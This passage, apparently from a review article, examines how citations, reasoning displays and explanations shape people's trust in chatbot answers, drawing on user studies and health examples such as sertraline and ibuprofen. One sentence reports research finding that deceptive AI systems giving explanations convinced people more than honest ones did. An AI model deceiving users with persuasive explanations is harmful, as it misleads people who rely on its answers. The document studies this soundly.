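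For seven of the queries, Li and Aral showed some people an answer with one link replaced by a broken or irrelevant one. This changed trust by −0.02 points, with an interval from about −0.05 to 0.01. They found that people didn't react to one bad link when the answer's other links were valid. They conclude more broadly that links raise trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated, but an answer with only bad links might do worse, at least among people who try to open them.

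Neither experiment tested whether people accept more wrong answers when there are citations. Ding and colleagues didn't score the answers for correctness, and Li and Aral kept the text the same with and without links. Their results are consistent with those of Kim and colleagues if citations make an answer look better to everyone but also let the minority who use them spot mistakes.

### What can be learned from people who chose to check?

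That minority is small. Of the 308 people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. Overall, people opened a source for 26% of the answers that included any. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud on a video call, and they checked sources 64% of the time when sources were available. They may well have been more diligent because a researcher was watching.

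People who opened a source did better when Theta was wrong:

| When Theta's answer was wrong | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No sources available | 19.5% |
| Sources available, none opened | 24.2% |
| At least one source opened | 37.0% |

The researchers chose at random which answers came with sources, but people decided for themselves whether to open one. Those who did may have been more careful, or may already have doubted the answer, so the differences in the table may not come from opening a source. The evidence for the effect of offering sources is much stronger than the evidence for the effect of opening them.

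As the bottom row shows, people gave the wrong answer 63% of the time even after opening a real and mostly accurate source, so getting them to click is evidently not enough. Perhaps they didn't find the relevant passage, misread it, or opened a page that didn't settle the question.

The same problem affects the other main finding by Ding and colleagues, that people trusted an answer less if they had checked its citations. The abstract describes this as a decrease in trust when participants checked, which makes it sound as if checking reduced their trust. There are at least three other explanations:

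- People checked because they already doubted the answer. The researchers' own theory predicts this, since it treats checking as a sign of missing trust.
- Some questions, such as difficult or controversial ones, led people both to check more and to trust less.
- Some checks were accidents. A row of five numbers is a bigger target for a passing mouse than a single number, and 58% of people with five citations "checked" at least once, compared with 25% of people with one.

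To measure the effect of checking sources, researchers would have to instruct a random half of the participants to open a source, then compare everyone in the two halves, including those who ignored the instruction. They could also test whether the effect varies with health literacy, which may influence both who opens a source and who understands it.

### How people question answers in real conversations

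Experiments on sources give people a task and often pay them to get it right. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) looked at what people do when no researcher has set them a task. It used a language model to classify 489,283 user replies to chatbot answers in two collections of real conversations, one shared publicly by users and one collected with users' consent. About 369,000 of the replies responded to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on without visibly questioning it.

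The 28.7% is close to the 26% of answers for which Theta's users opened a source, but the two figures measure different things. Someone who types "Are you sure?" is asking the chatbot to confirm its own answer, without checking anything outside the conversation. The records also don't include clicks on sources or searches elsewhere. A user who read the answer, phoned a pharmacist and never came back would not appear among the replies.

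Users questioned answers much more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned the chatbot in more than 70% of those exchanges. One challenge seemed to follow another mostly because of these differences between conversations, not because one doubtful exchange led to the next.

Biswas and Lin also compared how often chatbots mentioned evidence with how often they linked to it. Software found phrases invoking research, reports or experts in 31.9% of the answers, but a web address in only 1.33%. A phrase like "studies show" can make the sertraline answer sound well supported without giving the user anything to open.

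The real gap is probably smaller. In a small manual check, only two-thirds of the phrases the software flagged invoked an authority, which would bring the 31.9% down to about 21%. The saved conversations also seem to have lost many links that users saw. Perplexity's interface is built around sources, yet only 0.5% of its saved answers contain a web address.

Users were more likely to question answers that contained a link. Relative to carrying on, asking for evidence and disputing the answer were each about 1.8 times as common as after answers without one. Links may give people something to question an answer with, or chatbots may supply more links when the topic is disputed or the user is already sceptical. Biswas and Lin only observed conversations, so they can't tell which. They also didn't assess whether the answers were right, so we don't know whether the extra questioning was justified.

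### Linking every claim to its evidence

When a citation links to a whole document, the user has to find the relevant passage. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits a chatbot's answer and its source papers into individual claims, then matches them. The user can see which claims in the answer the papers support, which they don't, and which relevant claims from the papers the answer leaves out.

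The researchers tested PaperTrail on 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each had to improve two drafts of about 300 words written by a language model. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of the papers against possible criticism. Participants used PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler interface for the other. The simpler interface also showed the source passage when someone clicked on a sentence, so the experiment tested what claim-by-claim matching adds to showing sources.

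| Measure | Simpler interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the draft left unchanged, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust fell by 0.44 standard deviations, but people edited the drafts no more than before. Martin-Boyle and colleagues call this a trust-behaviour gap. One likely reason is that people didn't have time to fix mistakes, even if they believed a draft contained them. The researchers asked people to aim for 20 minutes per draft, and the system was slow. More than half mentioned the time pressure, and one participant reported relying on the AI more than usual because of it.

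The lower trust isn't necessarily better placed, either. People who found PaperTrail harder to use also trusted the model less (the correlation was 0.73), so some of the drop may reflect annoyance with a crowded screen. The interface also shows omitted claims on red cards. A short answer about four long papers has to omit most of their content, so the red cards could make even a good answer look bad.

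The reliance measure has a similar weakness because it counts how many words people changed, not whether they corrected mistakes. Someone who fixes one false number gets a higher reliance score than someone who rewrites three sound paragraphs, even though the fix does more good. PaperTrail may therefore have changed which edits people made without changing how much they edited. With only 26 people, the study could also have missed a moderate change in the amount of editing.

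### When the display admits that an answer is weak

*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) found a larger effect with a simpler display. Crowd workers saw two answers to the same question, one better than the other, and said which they trusted more. They then judged the same pair again with an explanation of each answer's basis. The workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them.

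The explanations were truthful and flagged the weaker answer, some as having "no traceable origin" and others as covering only one aspect of the topic and possibly missing important points. This is closer to a warning label than to a citation. Commercial chatbots rarely attach such labels to their answers, and to do so reliably they would have to identify which answers are weak. Łajewska and Balog knew which answers were weak because they had produced them on purpose, by giving the model poor passages or none at all.

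A model can write a correct answer without documents, so some workers may have had good reason to trust both answers equally. When workers explained their choices, several said sources were unnecessary for matters of opinion, and others preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. That preference could be a problem in health, where a brisk instruction is easier to act on than a careful one.

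The 300 comparisons also came from only 21 people, six of whom made 180 of them. Participants judged the same pair twice, with new information added in between, which may have hinted that they should change their minds. The study makes it plausible that people will heed an honest warning about what an answer is based on, but the size of the effect could be quite different with ordinary users who see one answer at a time.

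### How a knowledge graph produces its evidence

KNOWNET, described at the start, lets the model answer first and then looks for a supporting path in the graph. LinkQ, a system built by Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) for *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, gets the answer from the graph itself:

1. The language model asks the user to clarify the question until it is specific enough.
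2. It searches the graph for the entries and relations it needs, each of which has a code. In Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, the Academy Award for Best Picture is Q102427.
3. It uses these codes to write a query in the graph's own search language.
4. The user runs the query, and the graph returns the matching facts.
5. The model summarizes the results in ordinary language.

The facts come from the graph, so the model has less opportunity to invent them. But it can still pick the wrong code, write a valid query that answers a different question, or summarize the results badly.

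Suppose the sertraline user asks whether the two medicines interact, and the model searches the graph for a link labelled "interacts with". The graph may record only that each medicine raises the risk of stomach bleeding, as in the table at the start. The query then finds nothing, and the summary might report no known interaction. That answer would be dangerously wrong, even though every fact in the graph is correct. To catch the error, the user would have to notice that the query searched for the wrong kind of link.

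LinkQ is designed to make such mistakes visible. It shows the query with comments, a table that translates the codes into words, and a diagram of the query's path through the graph. Li and colleagues gave the system to 14 practitioners with experience of both knowledge graphs and language models, and deliberately included questions it tended to get wrong.

The practitioners liked the diagrams but tended to trust LinkQ too much. They accepted wrong results when the diagram matched their own idea of how to query the graph, or when the summary sounded plausible. Some thought up circumstances that could make an obviously wrong answer true. An accurate diagram of the query can still mislead people, because a sensible-looking path makes the result seem right.

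Users with less experience of knowledge graphs found little value in the query diagrams and stayed in the chat window. More experienced users studied the diagrams closely, and the most sceptical followed citations to the original articles. The study was qualitative and had few participants, so it can't show how much the diagrams themselves raised trust. But if a tidy graph can mislead practitioners, lay people are probably at least as easily misled.

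### Health graphs and simulated users

There is even less evidence about how health graphs affect people's judgement. Yan and colleagues evaluated KNOWNET through worked examples and interviews with experts, which can show whether specialists find the display useful but not how often it leads people to accept a wrong answer. The developers of HealthGenie, a 2025 system that combines a language model with a graph of nutritional information, ran a comparative experiment with users and reported that the system reduced effort and mental load. Those are worthwhile goals for someone planning meals around a health condition, but an easy-to-use display can still make bad advice more convincing.

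To avoid the cost of recruiting people, some researchers have a language model play the user. They give it an answer with supporting evidence and ask it to rate its trust in the answer or say whether it would follow the advice. The results measure one model's response to another's text rather than human trust, and the differences could easily matter. A simulated user processes every line of a graph path, whereas most of Theta's users never opened a source. Real users may also have a headache, be short of time or have a friend who takes both medicines without trouble.

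Simulated users can still help developers find confusing wording or broken links before a study with people begins. Simulated judgements could also replace human ones on a particular task if researchers first found that the two agree well enough, as Zhu and colleagues did for mathematics problems. Agreement on mathematics wouldn't carry over to patients reading about drug interactions, so a health display would need its own comparison between simulated users and its intended users.

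## Why do explanations make wrong answers more convincing?

Kim and colleagues found that one-sided explanations made people accept more of a chatbot's answers, both right and wrong. In the skin study, wrong diagnoses lowered lay people's accuracy more when the AI explained them. Radiologists, however, did better with step-by-step reasoning, so any account of why explanations mislead people should also cover the cases where they don't.

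### What experiments found before language models

Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' outputs understandable, ran into this problem before chatbots were common. Most of the systems they studied made a simple prediction and highlighted the words or numbers that had influenced it most. Several early experiments found that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI was usually much better at the task than the people. In an experiment on the nutritional content of food, people were right 46% of the time on their own and 74% of the time with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations would have looked helpful here even if they only persuaded people to follow the AI.

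In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Some of their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and the rest answered logic questions from the law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. Some participants saw its answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted phrases for reviews and one or two sentences for logic questions.

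In all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't improve accuracy further. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% when people saw the AI's confidence and 88% when the AI also highlighted phrases supporting its answer. The averages don't show that, for beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

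Bansal and colleagues conclude in their abstract that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether or not they were correct, but book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged a book review, people who saw highlighted phrases were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most of these mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes.

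At the time, the researchers found no software that could write reasonable explanations for the logic questions, so one of them wrote an argument for every option, including the wrong ones. A chatbot can now do this in seconds, and its arguments tend to look like careful reasoning. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) found that language models persuade mainly through logic, evidence and structured reasoning, whereas people rely more on emotion, personal testimony and social pressure. The models' arguments can still be false, and *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) reports that deceptive systems that explained themselves convinced people more than honest ones did.

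### Length and polish in place of argument

The best-known psychological account describes two routes to persuasion. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, distinguished a central route, in which people think through the arguments, from a peripheral one, in which they rely on cues such as who is speaking. Two years later, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, showed students a magazine advertisement with strong or weak arguments, featuring either sports stars or ordinary citizens. The quality of the arguments had more influence on students who were highly involved with the product, and the endorser had more influence on students who were not.

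People who care about an answer also need the ability to evaluate it to take the central route. In Shelly Chaiken's similar model, which *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarizes, people rely more on cues when something limits their ability to process a message. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) lists prior knowledge among the things that affect this ability. Someone taking sertraline has good reason to care whether ibuprofen is safe, but if they can't evaluate a claim about platelets, they may judge the answer by how thorough the explanation looks.

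Length is one such cue. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes an experiment in which people who apparently relied on cues agreed more with a message that had nine arguments than with one that had three.

Polished wording is a less dependable way to make an answer convincing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, extremely persuasive explanations raised reliance less than neutral ones did. The extremely persuasive explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, and people may resist a message once they recognize it as an attempt to persuade them. Ordinary chatbot explanations rarely sound like that, so they may not provoke this resistance.

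### Ease of reading mistaken for understanding

Another possible cause is *processing fluency*, the ease with which people take in information. Readers who follow each sentence easily may feel that they understand the subject, and then trust both their own judgement and the chatbot's answer too much. If so, rewriting an explanation in easier language should make people more confident even if the content stays the same.

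This is hard to test because changing a chatbot's style usually changes other things too. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), for example, making a chatbot warmer or adapting its answers to the user also changed the answers' length and readability, so the researchers couldn't separate these effects.

Fernandes and colleagues favour the fluency account for their logic-problem experiment because enjoyment of the chatbot, not trust, predicted participants' overestimation of their scores when both were analysed together. They used a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into steps, in this case from seeing reasoning to enjoying the chatbot, and from enjoyment to overestimation.

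The evidence for the first step is good, since the researchers assigned the displays at random. The second step is only a correlation between enjoying the chatbot and thinking one did well. A cheerful person may do both without either causing the other.

We can't reliably tell from the analysis whether enjoyment or trust better explains overestimation, either. The two were closely correlated (0.65), and each predicted overestimation about equally well when analysed alone. When they were analysed together, each additional standard deviation of enjoyment went with 0.15 standard deviations more overestimation, compared with 0.09 for trust, a difference that could easily be chance. The rating with less measurement error also tends to look like the stronger predictor in this kind of analysis, whatever the true cause. A similar analysis in *Personalized to Persuade* did link trust in the chatbot's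 competence to how far people's views shifted, though that is a different outcome from overestimating one's score.

The enjoyment questions are also a poor measure of fluency, because they were about whether the chatbot was interesting and exciting. The same questionnaire covered clarity and ease of use, but Fernandes and colleagues left those ratings out of the mediation analysis. People rated summaries as hardly any clearer or easier to use than answers alone. A better test would show everyone the same reasoning, randomly vary how easy it is to read, and separately vary how enjoyable the interface is.

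### Explanations without content

Perhaps people respond to the mere presence of a reason. In a 1970s experiment, a researcher asked people at a library's copying machine if they could go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many (93%) agreed when the researcher gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

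Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested this with a mock-up diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. She liked salad least and preferred to avoid it unless that affected the result too much. The app recommended salad for lunch anyway. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details because they were "necessary for the algorithm".

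| Explanations | Agreed that they trusted the algorithm | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Empty | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Real | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The difference in trust is striking even with ten people per group, although the difference in meal choices could be chance. But the explanations in the middle row did have some content. For the meals, the app told people that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation" because the algorithm had calculated it. Although that reason is empty, the claim about the best result matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to overrule the mother's dislike of salad. All four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for her, so they may have responded to this claim and not to being given a reason.

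Bad explanations can also lower people's opinion of an AI. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. An explanation that points to an irrelevant part of a picture looks wrong immediately, but people can accept an empty sentence as a reason if they don't think about it. Most chatbot explanations make sense on the surface, so they are unlikely to lower readers' opinion of the chatbot in this way.

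### The cost of checking

The accounts so far treat overreliance as a kind of mistake in thinking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat it as a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an answer, or of doing the task themselves, against what they gain by getting it right. In a simplified form, someone checks when

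q × L > C

where q is the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and C is the cost of a check that would reveal the mistake. An explanation reduces overreliance if it lowers C enough.

The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

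- In small and medium mazes, showing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong exits. In large ones, which take much longer to solve, people accepted fewer wrong exits if they saw the route highlighted.
- When the route was a list of directions ("left, left, up, right") instead of a highlighted line, people accepted about as many wrong exits as people without any explanation.
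- When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version.
- People accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

The results support the idea that people check more when checking is easy or well rewarded. But every wrong answer in these studies came with a visible mistake, and a chatbot's wrong answers may not. Someone can read every word about platelets and find nothing wrong, because the mistake is a missing fact.

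Cases in which an explanation does harm are also hard to reconcile with this account. Someone who finds that an explanation takes too much effort to check can ignore it, and should then do no worse than with the answer alone. Explaining the harm requires an additional assumption, for instance that people read the explanation instead of working on the problem themselves.

### Can the reader check the answer at all?

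In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. Knowing how the AI reached its answer is usually not enough for that. In their examples, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source lets people verify where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise at the beginning of a film review doesn't let them verify that the review is positive, because it may end in disappointment.

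Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five tasks where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they didn't. In the remaining three they did, but they did just as well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence.

This pattern looks almost too neat, perhaps partly because the results were already published when the researchers judged which explanations allowed verification. At least one case is also open to dispute. Fok and Weld count a trivia-game study among the five successes, but Bansal and colleagues, including both Fok and Weld, had apparently listed the same study among those in which people and AI together did not beat the AI alone.

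Still, verifiability fits much of the later evidence. Radiologists could compare the AI's reasoning with the scan. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, whereas one-sided explanations did not. Verifiability is less useful for predicting how many people will check. Most people in that experiment never opened a source, and the effort of checking explains this more easily.

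Fok and Weld also acknowledge that checking an explanation can sometimes confirm an answer but not refute it. If a proposed route through a maze crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit. Similarly, a sertraline user who finds a mistake in a chatbot's argument for avoiding ibuprofen has not learned that ibuprofen is safe.

### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts overlap, but they differ on what should happen when an explanation gets longer or a mistake becomes more serious.

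| Account | With a longer explanation | With higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Two routes | It convinces more people who can't judge the arguments. | People examine the arguments more closely if they are able to. |
| Fluency | It convinces more people only if it feels easy to follow. | No clear prediction. |
| Explanations without content | Length makes little difference. | An empty reason may stop working. |
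| Cost and benefit | People check less if checking takes longer. | People check more. |
| Verifiability | Length matters only if it makes the answer easier to check. | People do no better if they can't check the answer. |

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of explanation length. They asked 179 people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Most people lacked the knowledge to answer the questions alone. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and others with a short one of 24 to 34 words. The rest came with only a statement of the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

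People were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in those with none, and more confident still in those with a long one. But the explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person rated a right answer above a wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. Guessing would give 50%.

The experiment may have underestimated how much explanations can help, because it also varied how sure the model sounded, regardless of whether the model was likely to be right. These misleading signals would have made it harder for people to tell right answers from wrong ones at every explanation length. In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was 59% to 60%. The longer explanations also tended to contain more reasons, so the rise in confidence may not be due to length alone.

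In the hiring experiment in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), extensive reasoning raised agreement no more than brief reasoning did. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the brief reasoning, at about 60 words in the paper's example, was already twice as long as the short explanations in the other study. Extra words may matter less once an explanation looks complete.

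The tasks and measures also differed. People in the hiring experiment made their own decision first and could consult past cases, so they could judge the AI's answer by more than how its explanation looked. Each person also saw only one length of reasoning, and the measure was whether they agreed with the AI. Steyvers and colleagues showed each person all three lengths and used a probability scale, which can detect changes in confidence too small to alter a decision.

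This favours the two-route account, but only if length works as a cue mainly for people with little else to judge by. That condition is an after-the-fact attempt to reconcile the two experiments, which were not designed to test it. However, in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that act on programmed beliefs and goals, full explanations lowered trust compared with none. The researchers suspect that the explanations were too long or complex, which would fit the fluency account better.

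There is less evidence on the effect of stakes. The 50-cent bonus in the maze study made people more careful, as both the two-route and the cost accounts predict. But checking a maze takes only patience, and someone with a question about medicines may be highly motivated and still lack the knowledge to check the answer.

A combination of accounts probably fits best. Explanations often fail to help because they don't let users verify the answer, or because checking it takes too much effort. They sometimes do harm because users treat length, and perhaps ease of reading, as a sign that the answer is right.

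### When deferring makes sense

Accepting an answer without checking it can be reasonable. Fok and Weld object to judging each decision by whether the AI turned out to be right, since people can't know this in advance. They propose *strategy-graded reliance*, under which a person should follow the AI whenever it can be expected to do better than the person would alone. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, following the AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

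The multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues show that deferring can make sense even with a much weaker AI. The models were right only about half the time, and people chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When people overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The models were less accurate on these questions than on the rest, so people had some sense of when to be suspicious, but they didn't know enough to find a better answer.

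Even relying on cues can be reasonable. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, reject the division into two routes and argue that people treat both cues and arguments as evidence. If experts are usually right, their expertise is evidence for what they say. Likewise, a detailed explanation from a person may well be evidence that they know the subject, because it's hard to produce one otherwise.

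But this reasoning justifies extra trust in an *explained* answer only if convincing explanations accompany right answers more often than wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment:

odds after reading = odds before × (chance of such an explanation if right / chance of such an explanation if wrong)

Suppose a person and a chatbot are each right half the time. If the person can explain 80% of their right answers convincingly but only 20% of their wrong ones, a convincing explanation raises the probability that an answer is right from 50% to 80%. The chatbot might explain 90% of its right answers convincingly and 80% of its wrong ones, in which case a convincing explanation raises the probability only to 53%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a habit of trusting convincing explanations could work with people and mislead users of a chatbot. The mistake matters less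 when the chatbot is nearly always right. If it is right 95% of the time, a user who judges its explanations like the person's would put the probability at 98.7% after a convincing one, when it is actually 95.5%.

Deferring also requires people to know how accurate the AI is on questions like theirs and whether their own case is unusual. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. Similarly, if the sertraline user once had a stomach ulcer and hasn't told the chatbot, they have a reason not to rely on its usual accuracy.

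## What happens when the question is about health?

A person with a headache usually has nothing to check a chatbot's reasoning against, whereas a radiologist can compare an AI's reasoning with the scan and someone in a maze experiment can trace the route. Waiting to see whether the advice works isn't a reliable test either, because most minor illnesses clear up whatever people do. For example, advice to take antibiotics for a cold will seem to have worked if the person feels better a week later.

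The harm a mistake does also depends on which way the advice is wrong. If a chatbot wrongly sends someone with a harmless headache to a doctor, they lose a morning. If it wrongly reassures someone with temporal arteritis, an inflammation of arteries in the head, they may go blind. F, the share of wrong answers that people accept, counts the two mistakes equally. Suppose wrongly staying at home is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment. By the rule k / (k + 1), people should accept reassurance only if they are more than 99.5% sure it is right, but they should follow advice to see a doctor even if it has only a 1% chance of being right. An explanation that makes people more willing to accept any answer could therefore do good when the chatbot advises seeing a doctor, but serious harm when it advises staying at home.

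The actions that matter most come after the conversation, when the person books an appointment, takes a tablet or goes to bed. Most experiments end before then and measure what people think of an answer or what they say they would do.

### One-sentence reasons in symptom checkers

Before language models became common, people could use symptom checkers, apps that ask about symptoms and suggest a likely condition. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker* (Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021) looked at ten commercial symptom checkers and found that their explanations were typically a single sentence. Some explanations named the one or two symptoms that counted most, and others gave the number of people with the same symptoms who had received the same diagnosis.

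The researchers then showed 750 healthy British adults a three-minute video of a chatbot questioning someone with head pain. It diagnosed either a migraine or temporal arteritis and gave one of three explanations or none:

| Explanation | Migraine | Temporal arteritis |
|---|---|---|
| Main symptoms | The headache came on slowly, with nausea. | The temples, scalp and jaw are painful. |
| Similar cases | 8,217 people with these symptoms had a migraine. | 8,217 people with these symptoms had temporal arteritis. |
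| What would have changed the answer | Without nausea, it would have suggested a tension headache. | Without scalp and jaw pain, it would have suggested a migraine. |
| None | No statement | No statement |

The choice of explanation had no significant effect on trust for either migraine (p = 0.65) or temporal arteritis (p = 0.09). But the abstract states that explanations led to "significantly different levels of trust" when people needed more information, which a p-value of 0.09 doesn't support.

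The experiment doesn't show that explanations are useless, though. Only about 95 people saw each combination of disease and explanation. With groups of that size, comparing two explanations would miss a difference of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time. Reasoning summaries raised trust by roughly that much in the logic-problem experiment by Fernandes and colleagues. A one-sentence explanation may also be easy to overlook in a three-minute video, especially when the chatbot's questions already suggest which symptoms affect its answer.

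In the temporal arteritis group, 71.2% agreed that the person should follow the chatbot's advice, compared with 57.5% in the migraine group. The higher agreement may mostly reflect caution rather than trust in the diagnosis, since the chatbot told the person with temporal arteritis to see a doctor urgently.

Participants' comments may be more useful to designers. Of the 195 people who left one, 59 feared that the chatbot had missed a more serious disease. Woodcock and colleagues suggest that an explanation should cover the diseases the user already has in mind and say why they are unlikely. For example, telling someone worried about a stroke that the diagnosis would have been a migraine without jaw pain doesn't explain why a stroke is unlikely.

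### Explaining a doctor's diagnosis or making one

People ask chatbots to diagnose their symptoms, and also to explain or check a diagnosis from a doctor. Wang, Legg and colleagues (2026) compared the two uses in *Generative AI in healthcare*. They asked 98 people in Britain to imagine being the patient in 12 short exchanges with ChatGPT, six of each kind. The researchers wrote ChatGPT's answers in advance, with reasons, with a confidence score or with neither.

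| Trust, from 1 to 5 | ChatGPT makes the diagnosis | ChatGPT explains a doctor's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.85 | 2.75 |
| "81% sure" | 2.85 | 2.89 |
| Reasons | 2.66 | 3.14 |

Giving reasons raised trust by 0.39 points when ChatGPT explained a doctor's diagnosis but lowered it by 0.19 points when ChatGPT made the diagnosis itself. Willingness to use ChatGPT in future followed a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues recommend that a chatbot give clear explanations when discussing a doctor's diagnosis and avoid overly detailed justifications when making its own.

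The experiment is a weak basis for that advice because each combination of role and explanation used different illnesses. When ChatGPT made the diagnosis, the answers with reasons were about diabetes and pregnancy, while the answers without reasons were about chickenpox and eczema. A rash may be easier to recognize from a description than diabetes. The pregnancy answer also gave nicotine withdrawal as a possible cause and recommended a test, so readers had good reason to be less sure of it.

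In the other role, the answers with reasons were about rheumatoid arthritis and sleep apnoea, and included practical advice, such as avoiding alcohol before bed. The answers without reasons gave only a diagnosis, which was multiple sclerosis for one patient and a stroke for another. People may have rated these answers lower because they seemed a poor way to respond to a frightened patient. To isolate the effect of reasons, the researchers would have needed to show answers about the same illness with and without reasons.

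The researchers took the 81% confidence score from ChatGPT's result on a medical exam and used it for every illness, so it couldn't help anyone tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one. The diagnoses also all seem to have been right, so we can't tell from the study whether either role led people to trust ChatGPT when they shouldn't.

Most participants came through a university's recruitment system or social media. Their average age was 25, and 80 of the 98 were women. They took part between January and March 2024, and people's views of ChatGPT as a diagnostician may well have changed. Still, reasons are plausibly more welcome when a doctor has already made the decision, since the patient is then asking for an explanation and the doctor's judgement limits the damage a bad one can do.

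### Claims about expertise

Some chatbots describe the knowledge behind their advice in general terms and give users nothing to check. In *Tweaking the Messages and Approaching the Glass Box* (Shi, Xu and Chen, 2025), 374 American adults talked to a chatbot that encouraged them to seek help from friends and family if they had symptoms of depression. It told some of them that health professionals had provided its information, and others that it used machine learning to collect information online by itself.

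Trust averaged 8.33 out of 10 in the first group and 7.97 in the second, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. Every group was told something about the source, so professional knowledge may have raised trust, or the mention of a machine gathering its own information may have lowered it.

The effect on attitudes to seeking help is less certain than the abstract suggests. Attitudes were 0.27 points more favourable on a seven-point scale in the group that heard about health professionals, but the 95% interval (−0.07 to 0.61) includes zero. The claim that the statement improved attitudes rests on a mediation analysis in which the link from trust to attitudes is only a correlation, as in the logic-problem experiment. Shi and colleagues also excluded anyone who had a diagnosis of depression or had sought professional help for it in the past year, although 28% of the participants had symptom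 scores that called for further examination.

Labelling who wrote a text can have a similar effect. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave people health information written by either professionals or a language model, sometimes with the wrong label. In a survey, 142 people trusted text more when it was labelled as written by a human professional, whoever had actually written it. But when the labels were the same, they trusted the language model's text more than the professionals'. People seem to value professional authorship without being able to recognize it, which leaves them vulnerable to false claims about who is behind a chatbot.

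*Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that looked more like a reasoning trace. The 234 participants, all American adults, told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change, such as late-night snacking, and a situation that had left them with difficult feelings. One group saw only the chatbot's answers. The other two first saw five seconds of its "thinking", which stressed expertise for one group and emotional support for the other.

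| Rating | No thinking | Expertise | Emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust, from 0 to 100 | 61.7 | 71.6 | 65.4 |
| Empathy, from 0 to 100 | 45.8 | 52.2 | 55.6 |
| Warmth, from 1 to 7 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Competence, from 1 to 7 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

Compared with showing no thinking, the expertise display significantly raised only the first rating, and the emotional display significantly raised only empathy and warmth. The effects were similar for habits and feelings. Only one of the four questions behind the first rating was about trust. The others were about whether the chatbot understood the person's goals, needs and intentions.

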